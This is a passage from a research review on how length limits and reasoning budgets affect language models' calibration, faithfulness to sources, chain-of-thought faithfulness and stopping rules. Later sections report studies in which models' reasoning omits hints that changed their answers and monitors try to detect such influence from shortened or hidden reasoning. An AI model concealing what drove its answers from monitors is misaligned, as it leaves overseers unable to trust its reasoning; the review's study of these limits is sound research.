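| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning didn't lower accuracy, but it almost quadrupled the expected calibration error (ECE). A developer who trains a model to skip these steps could therefore damage its calibration without an accuracy test revealing it. The experiment only approximates such training, because GPT-4.1 edited the text afterward. The model may have been more confident simply because it was reading reasoning with the doubts removed.

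Yoon and colleagues prolonged the model's reasoning by adding "Wait" at the end, but calibration did not consistently improve. They suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the quantity. Another possibility is that the reasoning had already covered the plausible alternatives before they extended it.

### Expert ratings as the target

The best-known evidence that more reasoning harms calibration comes from *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). The researchers took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which rates its confidence in many findings as low, medium, high or very high. They hid these ratings and had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict them with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They repeated the test with 1,053 substances and other exposures that an international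 agency has classified by the strength of evidence that they cause cancer.

Overconfidence was measured by converting the labels to numbers from 0 to 3 and comparing the model's average with the experts'. On the climate statements, the model's overconfidence rose from 6% with no thinking to 21.3% with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. On the cancer classifications, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

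Accuracy followed a different pattern. On the climate statements, it rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with 64 to 192 tokens, fell to about 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% with the largest token budget. The early gain is only ten statements and could easily be noise, while the later drop is about 28.

The model in this study was estimating how sure scientists are of a statement, whereas Yoon and colleagues measured how sure a model is of its own answer. A model that gives a "high" rating to a statement experts hold with low confidence has misjudged the state of the evidence, even though the statement may still be true. On the cancer scale, a rating that is too high could also reflect a tendency to err on the side of warning people. The study is good evidence that a few hundred tokens of reasoning can raise such ratings, but it doesn't show that the model became more overconfident about its own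 answers.

With a search tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted 88.3% of the climate labels correctly. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC reports are online, with the label right after each statement, so the model may have found the labels there.

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports the opposite trend on tasks with several correct solutions. As these tasks became more complex, models with short reasoning found a smaller share of the solutions but stayed just as confident, while models with long reasoning became less confident. More time for reflection also reduced overconfidence. Searching for more solutions probably gives a model a reason to doubt that its list is complete, which rating a single climate statement doesn't do.

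### How an early guess could gain confidence

If reasoning does inflate confidence, one possible cause is lock-in, in which a model makes an early guess, writes text that supports it, and then treats that text as evidence. The earlier section on reasoning budgets gives an example of such text, where a model invented sources for a date it had guessed.

Suppose a model's first guess at a date is right half the time, and the model then writes five sentences supporting that guess. If each sentence were independent evidence, and 1.5 times as likely to appear after a right guess as after a wrong one, the odds that the guess is right would rise from even to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. The correct confidence would be 88%. But a model that defends whatever it guessed first would be just as likely to write such sentences after a wrong guess. The ratio for each sentence is then 1, and the correct confidence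 is still 50%.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, formalized this idea. In their account, the first step determines whether the answer is right, and confidence then grows with the amount of text that agrees with the first guess. They predicted that ECE would fall with a little reasoning, as the language model corrected superficial errors, and then rise with more.

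Their own test supports this only weakly. It used 47 trick questions and varied the amount of reasoning in only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, through prompt instructions. Only 42% of all responses contained a usable answer and confidence level. The ECE was 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with light, 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning, which is closer to the reverse of the predicted curve.

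The ECE figures also contradict the study's other results. Without reasoning, the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.49. ECE averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap, and a value of 0.044 is impossible. The overall gap is probably the safer figure. It shrank to about 0.25 with heavy reasoning, as accuracy rose from 46% to 74% while average confidence rose only about three points from 95%. By this measure, the model was most overconfident when it didn't reason.

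Other studies give lock-in better support. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) cut off reasoning at several points and sampled eight continuations from each. The answers agreed more as the reasoning went on, and by the end they agreed strongly whether right or wrong. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that uncertainty fell similarly during correct and incorrect reasoning, though the two differed enough in places to help predict which answers were right.

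Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with themselves, with reasoning switched on and off. Each model answered every question eight times. If n of a question's answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

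If three of four wrong answers are the same, C is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 0.5. Reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons, meaning that wrong answers matched each other more often. For the 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the average rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Agreement still helped separate right answers from wrong ones in both modes, but in most comparisons it did so slightly less well with reasoning on.

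The probability of the answer tokens changed more. Althoubi combined six confidence signals into one score for each model. For the smaller Qwen3 model, a higher answer probability counted toward correctness with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. One interpretation is that the reasoning has already settled the answer before the model writes it, so the probability only reflects how firmly it was settled. But the six signals overlap, so a signal's weight in the combined score can change sign even if its own relationship to correctness does not. For the larger model, the weight on answer probability was negative in both modes.

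### Evidence that arrives after a choice

People's confidence can also change after they have decided. In 2010, the psychologists Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer extended the diffusion model to explain this. In their account, a person chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold z, as usual, but keeps gathering evidence for a further time τ before rating their confidence. With a drift of v, the average evidence in favor of the chosen option at the time of the rating is

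- after a correct choice: z + vτ
- after a wrong choice: z − vτ

If the person rates their confidence immediately, τ is zero and the evidence is equally strong whether the choice is right or wrong, so for questions of equal difficulty confidence can't distinguish the two. With z and v both at 1 and τ at 0.5, the total evidence is 1.5 for a correct choice and 0.5 for a wrong one. The extra time can't change the choice, but it makes the person more confident in correct choices and less confident in wrong ones. With zero drift, it has neither effect on confidence.

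This goes wrong under lock-in, when a language model writes text in favor of whatever it chose. If it does so at a rate u, the total becomes z + uτ after both correct and wrong choices, so confidence rises in both cases but the difference between them doesn't. A model that considers alternatives comes closer to the human case, which may be why removing the alternatives did so much damage in Yoon and colleagues' experiment.

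Their prompt also had a stage that resembles τ, in which the model assessed its confidence after working out an answer. Removing this stage lowered the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.763 on TriviaQA and from 0.749 to 0.718 on a second set of questions. This suggests that a length limit that leaves no room between the answer and the confidence level slightly lowers AUROC, and that most of the useful doubt arises before this stage.

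### Longer responses are more often wrong

A response's length helps predict whether it is right. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) had two small models answer every question in three factual sets ten times. The average length of the ten answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.713 for Mistral 7B, close to semantic entropy's 0.773 and 0.732. Refusals may explain part of this, because the study counted them as hallucinations and a polite refusal is longer than a name or a date.

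Wrong responses also tend to be longer than correct ones in 2026 reasoning models. Braun and colleagues tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 on four benchmarks. The median wrong response was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. Length alone predicted whether a response was wrong with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.70, about the same as semantic entropy, which needed ten responses to each question.

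Some measures of confidence turn out to measure length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems from a small reasoning model and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. A popular score, the lowest average token confidence in any stretch of 2,048 tokens, had an AUROC of 0.585 on competition problems and 0.625 on grade-school ones. Preferring the shorter solution scored 0.715 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the confidence score was no better than chance. The score depends on length partly because a longer text has more stretches in which confidence can dip.

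Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" has the same problem. In Althoubi's data, the count predicted errors well for one model (0.807), but not at all after controlling for length (0.474).

As with people's response times, a pattern under one fixed limit doesn't mean that a shorter limit would make a model more accurate. In this invented example, a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions with a small budget and then with a large one:

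| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90 correct, 400 tokens each | 95 correct, 500 tokens each |
| Hard questions | 20 correct, 1,000 tokens each | 60 correct, 4,000 tokens each |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 77.5% |
| Average length of correct responses | 509 tokens | 1,855 tokens |
| Average length of wrong responses | 933 tokens | 3,611 tokens |

With either budget, wrong responses are almost twice as long as correct ones, because most of them answer hard questions. The larger budget still makes the model more accurate on both easy and hard questions.

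*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) reports that longer responses on six mathematics benchmarks were more often wrong, even among those that finished well short of the token limit. But lowering the limit for three of the models reduced their accuracy.

Mallappa found the pattern even among solutions to the same problem, so difficulty doesn't fully explain it. An attempt that runs into trouble probably gets longer as the model backtracks and tries again. Stopping it early would shorten the response without fixing the mistake.

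A length limit can also stop response length from indicating which answers are doubtful. If a cap cuts off most responses at 500 tokens, those responses all have the same length. How well length works as a signal also depends on the task. In Althoubi's tests, length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions.

### Why the studies disagree

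Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improves calibration, while Lacombe and colleagues found that it makes calibration worse, mostly because they tested different tasks. The trivia questions in the first study have right answers, and a model can better judge how secure its answer is by considering alternatives. The expert ratings of evidence in the second depend on research the model may not remember, which further reasoning can't supply.

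Some of the other differences come from how confidence is measured. As reasoning continues, a model's repeated answers converge whether they are right or wrong, so measures based on agreement assign higher confidence to its mistakes. The model's stated confidence in a single answer can meanwhile become more accurate, because the model can take into account the alternatives it considered. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that three ways of estimating confidence gave different values even for the same piece of reasoning.

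A long response often indicates a hard question, and therefore warrants low confidence, if the model determined the length itself. Length that a researcher added by inserting "Wait" or a counting sequence is not evidence about the question. Reasoning that is cut off too early omits doubts the model would have expressed later. The evidence on stated confidence therefore favors letting a reasoning model finish, but gives little reason to make it continue past that point.

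A stronger test would use the randomly assigned budgets that Wang proposed, record all three kinds of confidence, and reserve the same space for the stated confidence level in every answer. Until someone runs one, developers who rely on a confidence cut-off should recheck it whenever they change a length setting. Althoubi found that a combined score tuned on Gemma 3 models still ranked Olmo 3 answers well, but its ECE was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score tuned on Olmo 3. Changing the reasoning budget could similarly preserve the ranking of answers but change the accuracy that an 80% cut-off corresponds to.

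## Length limits and faithfulness to sources and to the model's own reasoning

A summary can be unfaithful because it contains something its source doesn't support, or because it drops a qualification and turns a narrow finding into a broad one. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting such errors, separates unsupported detail from overgeneralization. A high word target should lead to more unsupported details because the model has more space to fill, while a tight limit should lead to more overgeneralization because it leaves less room for qualifications. Experiments only partly support each of these expectations.

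### Unsupported claims at the end of a summary

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They requested either 100 to 200 words or a length that grew with the document, up to 2,000 words. They split the summaries into atomic facts and had another model score from 0 to 1 how strongly the source supported each fact. The table shows average scores for the longer summaries of Wikipedia articles.

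| | Words requested | First four fifths | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000-token source | 200–250 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000-token source | 1,600–2,000 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B, 1,000-token source | 200–250 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B, 8,000-token source | 1,600–2,000 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The last fifth of Llama's summaries scored 3 to 12 points below the rest at all eight source lengths. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 7B also got worse toward the end, while Mistral showed no consistent decline. In these longer summaries, the source and the summary grew together, so either length could explain the decline. But in the short summaries, the decline was about the same for the shortest and longest sources, so source length probably isn't the cause.

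A weak ending doesn't make a long summary much less faithful overall. Averaged over all five parts, Llama scored 0.72 on its shortest summaries and 0.70 on summaries about eight times as long. A separate check with GPT-4 gave 83.3% for the short summaries and 86.8% for the long ones. Support seems to weaken near the end of a summary whatever its length, so a lower word limit may move the weak part instead of removing it.

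Fact exhaustion is a less likely explanation here than for closed-book answers, because the model still has the document. Yang and colleagues tested two other explanations. Human-written news summaries became less faithful in the middle but recovered by the end, so the decline isn't a feature of all summaries. The researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Llama gave almost four times as much weight to the last sentence of its summary as to the first or middle one, while Mistral weighted the three about equally. The researchers infer that models make more unsupported claims when they attend more to their own text.

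This comparison covers two models, and another result fits it poorly. A method meant to keep the output closer to the source raised Llama's average score for the first four fifths of the summary from 0.74 to 0.80 but left the last fifth at 0.64. Summarizing the document in chunks and merging the results worked better, raising the last fifth to 0.75. The scoring may also exaggerate the problem. It compared each fact with one piece of the source at a time, so a closing sentence that correctly combined several passages could get a low score.

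*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) compared summaries with and without a length limit. The limit reduced unfaithfulness from 9.0% to 5.6% for Llama-70B and from 1.2% to 1.0% for ALLaM, but raised it from 15.7% to 18.2% for Jais-70B. The paper acknowledges that a shorter summary has fewer places for an error, so the reductions don't necessarily mean that each claim became more reliable. The same effect would tend to lower the rate for Jais, which makes its increase hard to dismiss.

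### A finding cut to ten words

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a summary's conclusion as broader than the original's if it dropped a quantity ("patients" instead of "75% of patients"), moved a result from past to present tense, or turned a result into a recommendation.

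One of the abstracts reported a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. Its conclusion took 43 words to give the dose, the comparison with placebo, the 26-week duration, the patients' age and condition, their other treatments, and the lack of effect on body mass index (BMI). Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug an "effective and safe treatment option" for youths with type 2 diabetes. Some invented shorter versions show what a word limit requires a model to drop:

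| Possible summary | Words | What is missing or added |
|---|---|---|
| "Over 26 weeks, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on BMI." | 22 | Exact doses and other treatments missing |
| "In diabetic youths, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo." | 10 | Dose, duration, type of diabetes, other treatments and BMI also missing |
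| "Dulaglutide safely and effectively treats type 2 diabetes in youths." | 10 | Comparison with placebo also missing, safety claim added |

No ten-word version can keep all the qualifications, but the second still describes a trial result. The third is just as short but makes a much broader claim. It also includes a word about safety, which the trial's conclusion didn't mention, so a very short summary can add unsupported information as well as overgeneralize.

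When summarizing texts, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. The Claude models' summaries were not significantly broader than the originals. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

Peters and Chin-Yee varied the prompt and the randomness of the output but not the length, so they can't show how much of the broadening came from brevity. Some of it clearly didn't, since changing "was associated" to "is associated" saves no words. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in expert-written summaries of 100 medical articles. The expert summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, so people can evidently shorten a finding without broadening it.

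*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) varied length by compressing transcripts of Japanese medical videos. Compression tended to remove informal expressions of uncertainty, and any increase in formal ones was smaller than this loss. Qualifications can also be missing from the text a model receives. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. That study compared existing texts and set no length limit, but it suggests that a model working from abstracts can overstate findings however long its answer is allowed to be.

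### When the document doesn't contain the answer

Shorter reasoning can also affect how faithful a model is to its sources. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that the accompanying document can't answer and measured how often the models said so. They tested the instruction "Be concise" and several kinds of training, including L1, which teaches a model to keep its reasoning to a given length.

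| Share of correct responses | Original model | "Be concise." | L1 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 51.0% | 48.8% | 34.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.2% | 60.4% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

The large losses were all in models with 1.5 billion parameters. A different training method lowered another model of that size from 53.2% to 36.4%, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason more briefly improved from 67.4% to 73.0%. Training changes more than length, so these figures don't isolate the effect of shorter reasoning. The instruction leaves the model itself unchanged, and its effect never exceeded 2.4 points.

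*ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a small model that checks claims against documents. The model was most accurate when its reasoning was medium in length. With very short reasoning, it tended to accept claims that merely shared words with the source. The model set the length of its own reasoning, and it wrote more about harder claims.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by changing the reasoning or the question and seeing how the answer responds, because they can't directly read the process that produced it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced a truncation test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a 175-billion-parameter model reason through multiple-choice questions, usually in three to six sentences. They then cut the reasoning after each sentence, or removed it entirely, and asked for an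 answer. If the model gives the same answer after the first of four sentences as after all four, the last three probably didn't produce that answer.

The test's score is roughly the share of answers that differ from the final one, averaged across the cutting points. A score of zero means cutting never changed the answer.

| Questions | Truncation score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
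|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the answers on more than 60% of the algebra questions but on fewer than 10% of the easy science questions. On the logic questions it often changed answers without improving accuracy, and on HellaSwag it reduced accuracy. The test therefore measures whether the reasoning influences the answer, not whether the answer is correct.

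Faithful reasoning can lead to a false answer. One algebra question required calculating 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, the model continued from there to 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Its answer was wrong because it followed the written reasoning. Conversely, a model that can answer a science question correctly without written reasoning can still give the true answer alongside an explanation that had no part in producing it.

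*LIFT* (2025) gives a version of the test that uses probabilities. For answer a, question q and reasoning steps r₁ to rₙ, the score of step i is

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% after the full reasoning and 30% after two steps, the score of step 3 is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1, so the text from that step onward matters a good deal. If the probability were already 88% after two steps, the score would be about 0.02.

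If a model gives the same answer after part of its reasoning is cut, it may still have used that part when it was there. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out that a model may have several ways to reach the same answer, or may make up for a missing step without writing it. Lanham and colleagues also found that inserting a mistake changed answers more often than cutting the text did, on all eight sets of questions, so a model can be influenced by reasoning it doesn't need. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) treats cutting text as a test of whether a model needs its reasoning, and inserting mistakes as a complementary test of whether the reasoning constrains it.

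The last steps of a model's reasoning often seem to matter least to its answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that steps beyond a point 70% to 100% of the way through had little influence on the answer or made it worse. On grade-school math problems, this point was the fifth of six steps. Removing only the text after this point should lose little information about what produced the answer, but a fixed token limit will fall before it on some questions and after it on others.

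### Hints that go unmentioned

The hint test, used by Yanda Chen and colleagues in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), checks whether a model's reasoning mentions something known to have changed its answer. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors option B. If the model switches to B, its reasoning counts as faithful only if it acknowledges the hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

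Chen's team also found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. This is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that a shorter limit would make a model mention the hint.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, which Young suggests was partly because the hints were more explicit. The judging method also affected the average, which was 69.7% with one automated judge and 82.6% with another procedure.

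Models that wrote more were not consistently more or less faithful. OLMo-3-7B-Think had the longest reasoning, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and acknowledged 56.9% of hints. GPT-OSS-120B had a median of 951 tokens and acknowledged 84.9%. The earlier finding compared longer and shorter responses by the same model, so this comparison between models doesn't contradict it.

In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of influenced responses mentioned the hint in the reasoning, but only 28.6% mentioned it in the visible answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt told models to select exactly one option, which called for little explanation in the answer. An instruction to be brief could also lead models to omit the hint from the answer, even if their reasoning is unchanged.

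Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning without the hint may be incomplete instead of unfaithful, because any readable explanation leaves out some of the computation. They sampled many responses to each question and estimated how often at least one of k would mention the hint. If c of n influenced responses mention it, the probability is

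1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For hints from a professor, the small model Gemma 3 4B came close to 90% with 16 responses. For two less conversational kinds of hint, extra responses made little difference.

The paper attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but the experiment varied the number of responses, not their length. The experiment also provides little information about what a reader learns from a single response. If each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 did would still be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%.

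### Decorative text and missing steps

Shortening the reasoning can remove text that did not help the model answer correctly. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared longer and shorter wordings of the same reasoning plan. For reasoning models, the extra words made almost no difference to accuracy on competition mathematics.

Shortening a model's reasoning can also remove steps the model needed. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), training with a length penalty cut a one-billion-parameter model's responses to grade-school math problems from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The drop suggests that the model was not doing the missing steps internally.

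A model may still work through intermediate steps without writing them down. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes training that moves these steps from the text into the model's internal states, with accuracy comparable to that of written reasoning. An accuracy test can't distinguish this from the removal of padding, although readers lose much more information when the steps are hidden. Gekhman and colleagues' result with "Let me think." raises a similar problem, because meaningless text improved the model's answers without showing how it reached them. Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit from filler in their 2023 model.

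### What a reader can learn from shortened reasoning

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured this loss of information directly. They used three methods to train three open models to reason more briefly, and tested 15 combinations of model, method and length. Their measure of faithfulness, from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), is based on the assumption that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do next.

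Other language models saw a question and the model's answer, for example whether a patient had diabetes. They then predicted its answer about a similar patient, first without seeing its reasoning and then with it. If their accuracy was a₀ without the reasoning and a₁ with it, then

predictive gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

An improvement from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. The gain was significantly lower after training in 11 of the 15 combinations, but not in all of them:

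| Model | Training reward | Cut in reasoning length | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | Meeting a stated length (L1) | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Being shorter than other attempts | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Being shorter than other attempts | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

Much of the loss came from models that had become less consistent. If a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time, nobody can correctly predict its answer more than 60% of the time, however good its explanation. Changes in predictive gain correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

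On the diabetes questions, the original Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the others. After L1 training with a medium budget, it answered "yes" in 91% of responses about patients in the diabetic range and in roughly a quarter of responses about patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, but the predictive gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8% because the model's answers no longer matched that explanation reliably. In some cases, the reasoning text itself also became less useful. When the model's answer changed between two similar patients, the reasoning already misled the predictors slightly before training. After training, it misled them by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 combinations.

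Shortened reasoning was better at revealing outside influences. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added cues to the questions. A second model, the monitor, read only the reasoning and judged whether the cue had changed the answer. The monitor was scored from 0 to 1 on how well it caught influenced answers without flagging uninfluenced ones. When the cue was a user's opinion, which a model can mention in a single sentence, the monitor's score for each trained model was at most 0.08 below its score for the original model, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter.

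When medical questions contained misleading cues, such as a claim that most colleagues favor a particular option, the score fell by 0.1 or less in most cases. But at the smallest budget, 512 tokens, it fell by more than 0.2 for all three models. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62. In some responses the reasoning no longer mentioned the cue, and in others it mentioned the cue but didn't present it as the reason for the answer.

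The size of the cut predicted these losses better than the number of tokens left. Olmo3-7B at the smallest budget wrote more than Qwen3-8B after a milder form of training, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Differences between the models could explain part of that gap. Comparing budgets for L1-trained Qwen3-4B avoids this problem because only the requested length changed, and losses were again larger at smaller budgets.

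Earlier results are also mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on what a monitor could detect, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor could detect less under a length penalty in simple artificial tasks.

These experiments gave the monitor the full reasoning text, but users of commercial models often get only a summary of it. Some Anthropic models omitted it by default in May 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Like any summary, a summary of the reasoning can lose qualifications, and it may leave out a hint that the original reasoning mentioned.

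## Rules for deciding when to stop

Most of the limits described so far are the same for every question. A stopping rule instead ends the reasoning based on how it is going, so a hard problem can get more tokens than an easy one. On mathematics, such rules can save many tokens but rarely improve accuracy much. Researchers have hardly tested them on recalling facts.

### The best threshold for evidence of one quality

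A person who has an hour to answer as many questions as possible can do badly by rushing or by taking too much care. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, proved that the diffusion model always has one threshold that maximizes the reward rate, the number of correct responses per unit of time:

reward rate = (1 − error rate) / (mean decision time + D)

Here D is the delay between a response and the next question. With a delay of 5, the thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 from the earlier example give 14.0, 15.3 and 14.2 correct responses per 100 units of time, so a threshold of 1 is best. With a delay of 20, they give 3.6, 4.2 and 4.5. A threshold of 2 is now best, because deciding takes up a smaller share of the total time. Heitz cites experiments in which people came close to the best threshold, even when it changed between blocks of trials.

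A constant threshold is best when all the questions are equally hard, but not always when some are harder than others. In *Time-varying decision boundaries*, Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017) calculated the best stopping rule when difficulty varies. In their example, a financial advisor watches the price of an asset go up or down before recommending whether to buy or sell. If rising assets go up 70% of the time and falling ones 30%, the advisor should wait until one direction leads by five, however long that takes. If every price moves at random, the advisor should guess immediately, because watching provides no information.

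If some of the assets move at random and others don't, the advisor should accept a smaller lead as time passes, and eventually guess with no lead. If half of the assets are random, and ups and downs are equal after 10 observations, Bayes' rule gives a 71% chance that the asset is random. If they are still equal after 20 observations, the chance is 85%, and after 40 it is 97%.

Closed-book questions are a similar mixture, because a model has learned the facts needed to answer some and not others. If it has reasoned for a long time without getting closer to an answer, it has probably not learned the fact. It can then abstain, unlike the advisor in the basic version of the task.

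### Accuracy minus the cost of tokens

A developer can apply the same idea by putting a price on tokens. If p(n) is the probability of a correct answer after n tokens and c is the cost of a token, then

expected score = p(n) − c × n

More reasoning is worthwhile as long as the increase in the chance of a correct answer outweighs the extra tokens used. In an invented example, a model answers 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. It gets 96% of the easy ones right after 200 tokens and does not improve after that. It gets 20% of the hard ones right until it has written 3,000 tokens, and 80% after that.

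| | 1,600 tokens for every question | 200 for easy questions, 3,000 for hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions correct | 48 | 48 |
| Hard questions correct | 10 | 40 |
| Total tokens | 160,000 | 160,000 |

The fixed limit wastes 1,400 tokens on each easy question and stops each hard one 1,400 tokens too soon. With the same total number of tokens, the flexible limit gives 30 more correct answers. If the penalty is 0.0001 points per token, solving a hard question loses 0.3 points but adds 0.6 to the expected score, so the model should solve it. At 0.0003 points per token, the penalty would be 0.9 points, and the model should guess at once.

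In practice, nobody knows these curves for a new question. A stopping rule has to estimate from the reasoning itself whether continuing will help.

### The answer now and the answer at the end

Some systems make this estimate by predicting whether the model will end up with the right answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, showed in November that this prediction isn't enough. They distinguish the commitment, the probability that the answer the model would give now is right, from the verdict, the probability that its final answer will be right. Two runs of reasoning can have the same verdict and call for opposite decisions:

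| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now is right (commitment) | 75% | 25% |
| Final answer will be right (verdict) | 50% | 50% |
| Effect of stopping now | Gains 25 points | Loses 25 points |

Tracking the forecast over time doesn't help either, because it can stay level while the current answer gets worse. An accurate forecast of whether the final answer will be correct already accounts for any predictable harm from further reasoning. If a 50% forecast were predictably going to fall to 40%, it should have been 40% already.

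With a token cost of c and an expected K more tokens, the value of continuing is

verdict − commitment − c × K

Suppose a third run has a commitment of 50% and a verdict of 55%, and needs another 1,000 tokens at 0.0001 points each. Continuing is worth 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 points, so a developer should stop the run, even though continuing would make the answer slightly more accurate.

Zhou and colleagues tested how often further reasoning does harm. They took 379 points at which a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had the right answer to a problem from MATH-500, a set of competition-style questions, and had the model continue four times from each point. The model lost the right answer in 3.6% of these continuations, and most of the losses came from a few problems. At 348 of the points, it never lost the answer. These figures measure only the harm of continuing, not the benefit, because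 they exclude wrong answers that the model would have corrected.

A model's current answer can also be a poor guide to the one it would reach if it continued. At 90 of these points, the researchers inserted a remark that the model had made an error and that some wrong answer was correct. The model was right 32.2% of the time when they stopped it right after the remark and 93.6% of the time when they let it continue, almost the same as without the remark.

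The study also casts doubt on some reports that accuracy falls at long budgets. Suppose four runs are unfinished and three of them have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the unfinished runs drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. For the 1.5B model, accuracy among unfinished runs fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens because correct runs had finished and left the group. The runs that continued became 8.5 points more accurate. All six models showed this improvement within continuing runs.

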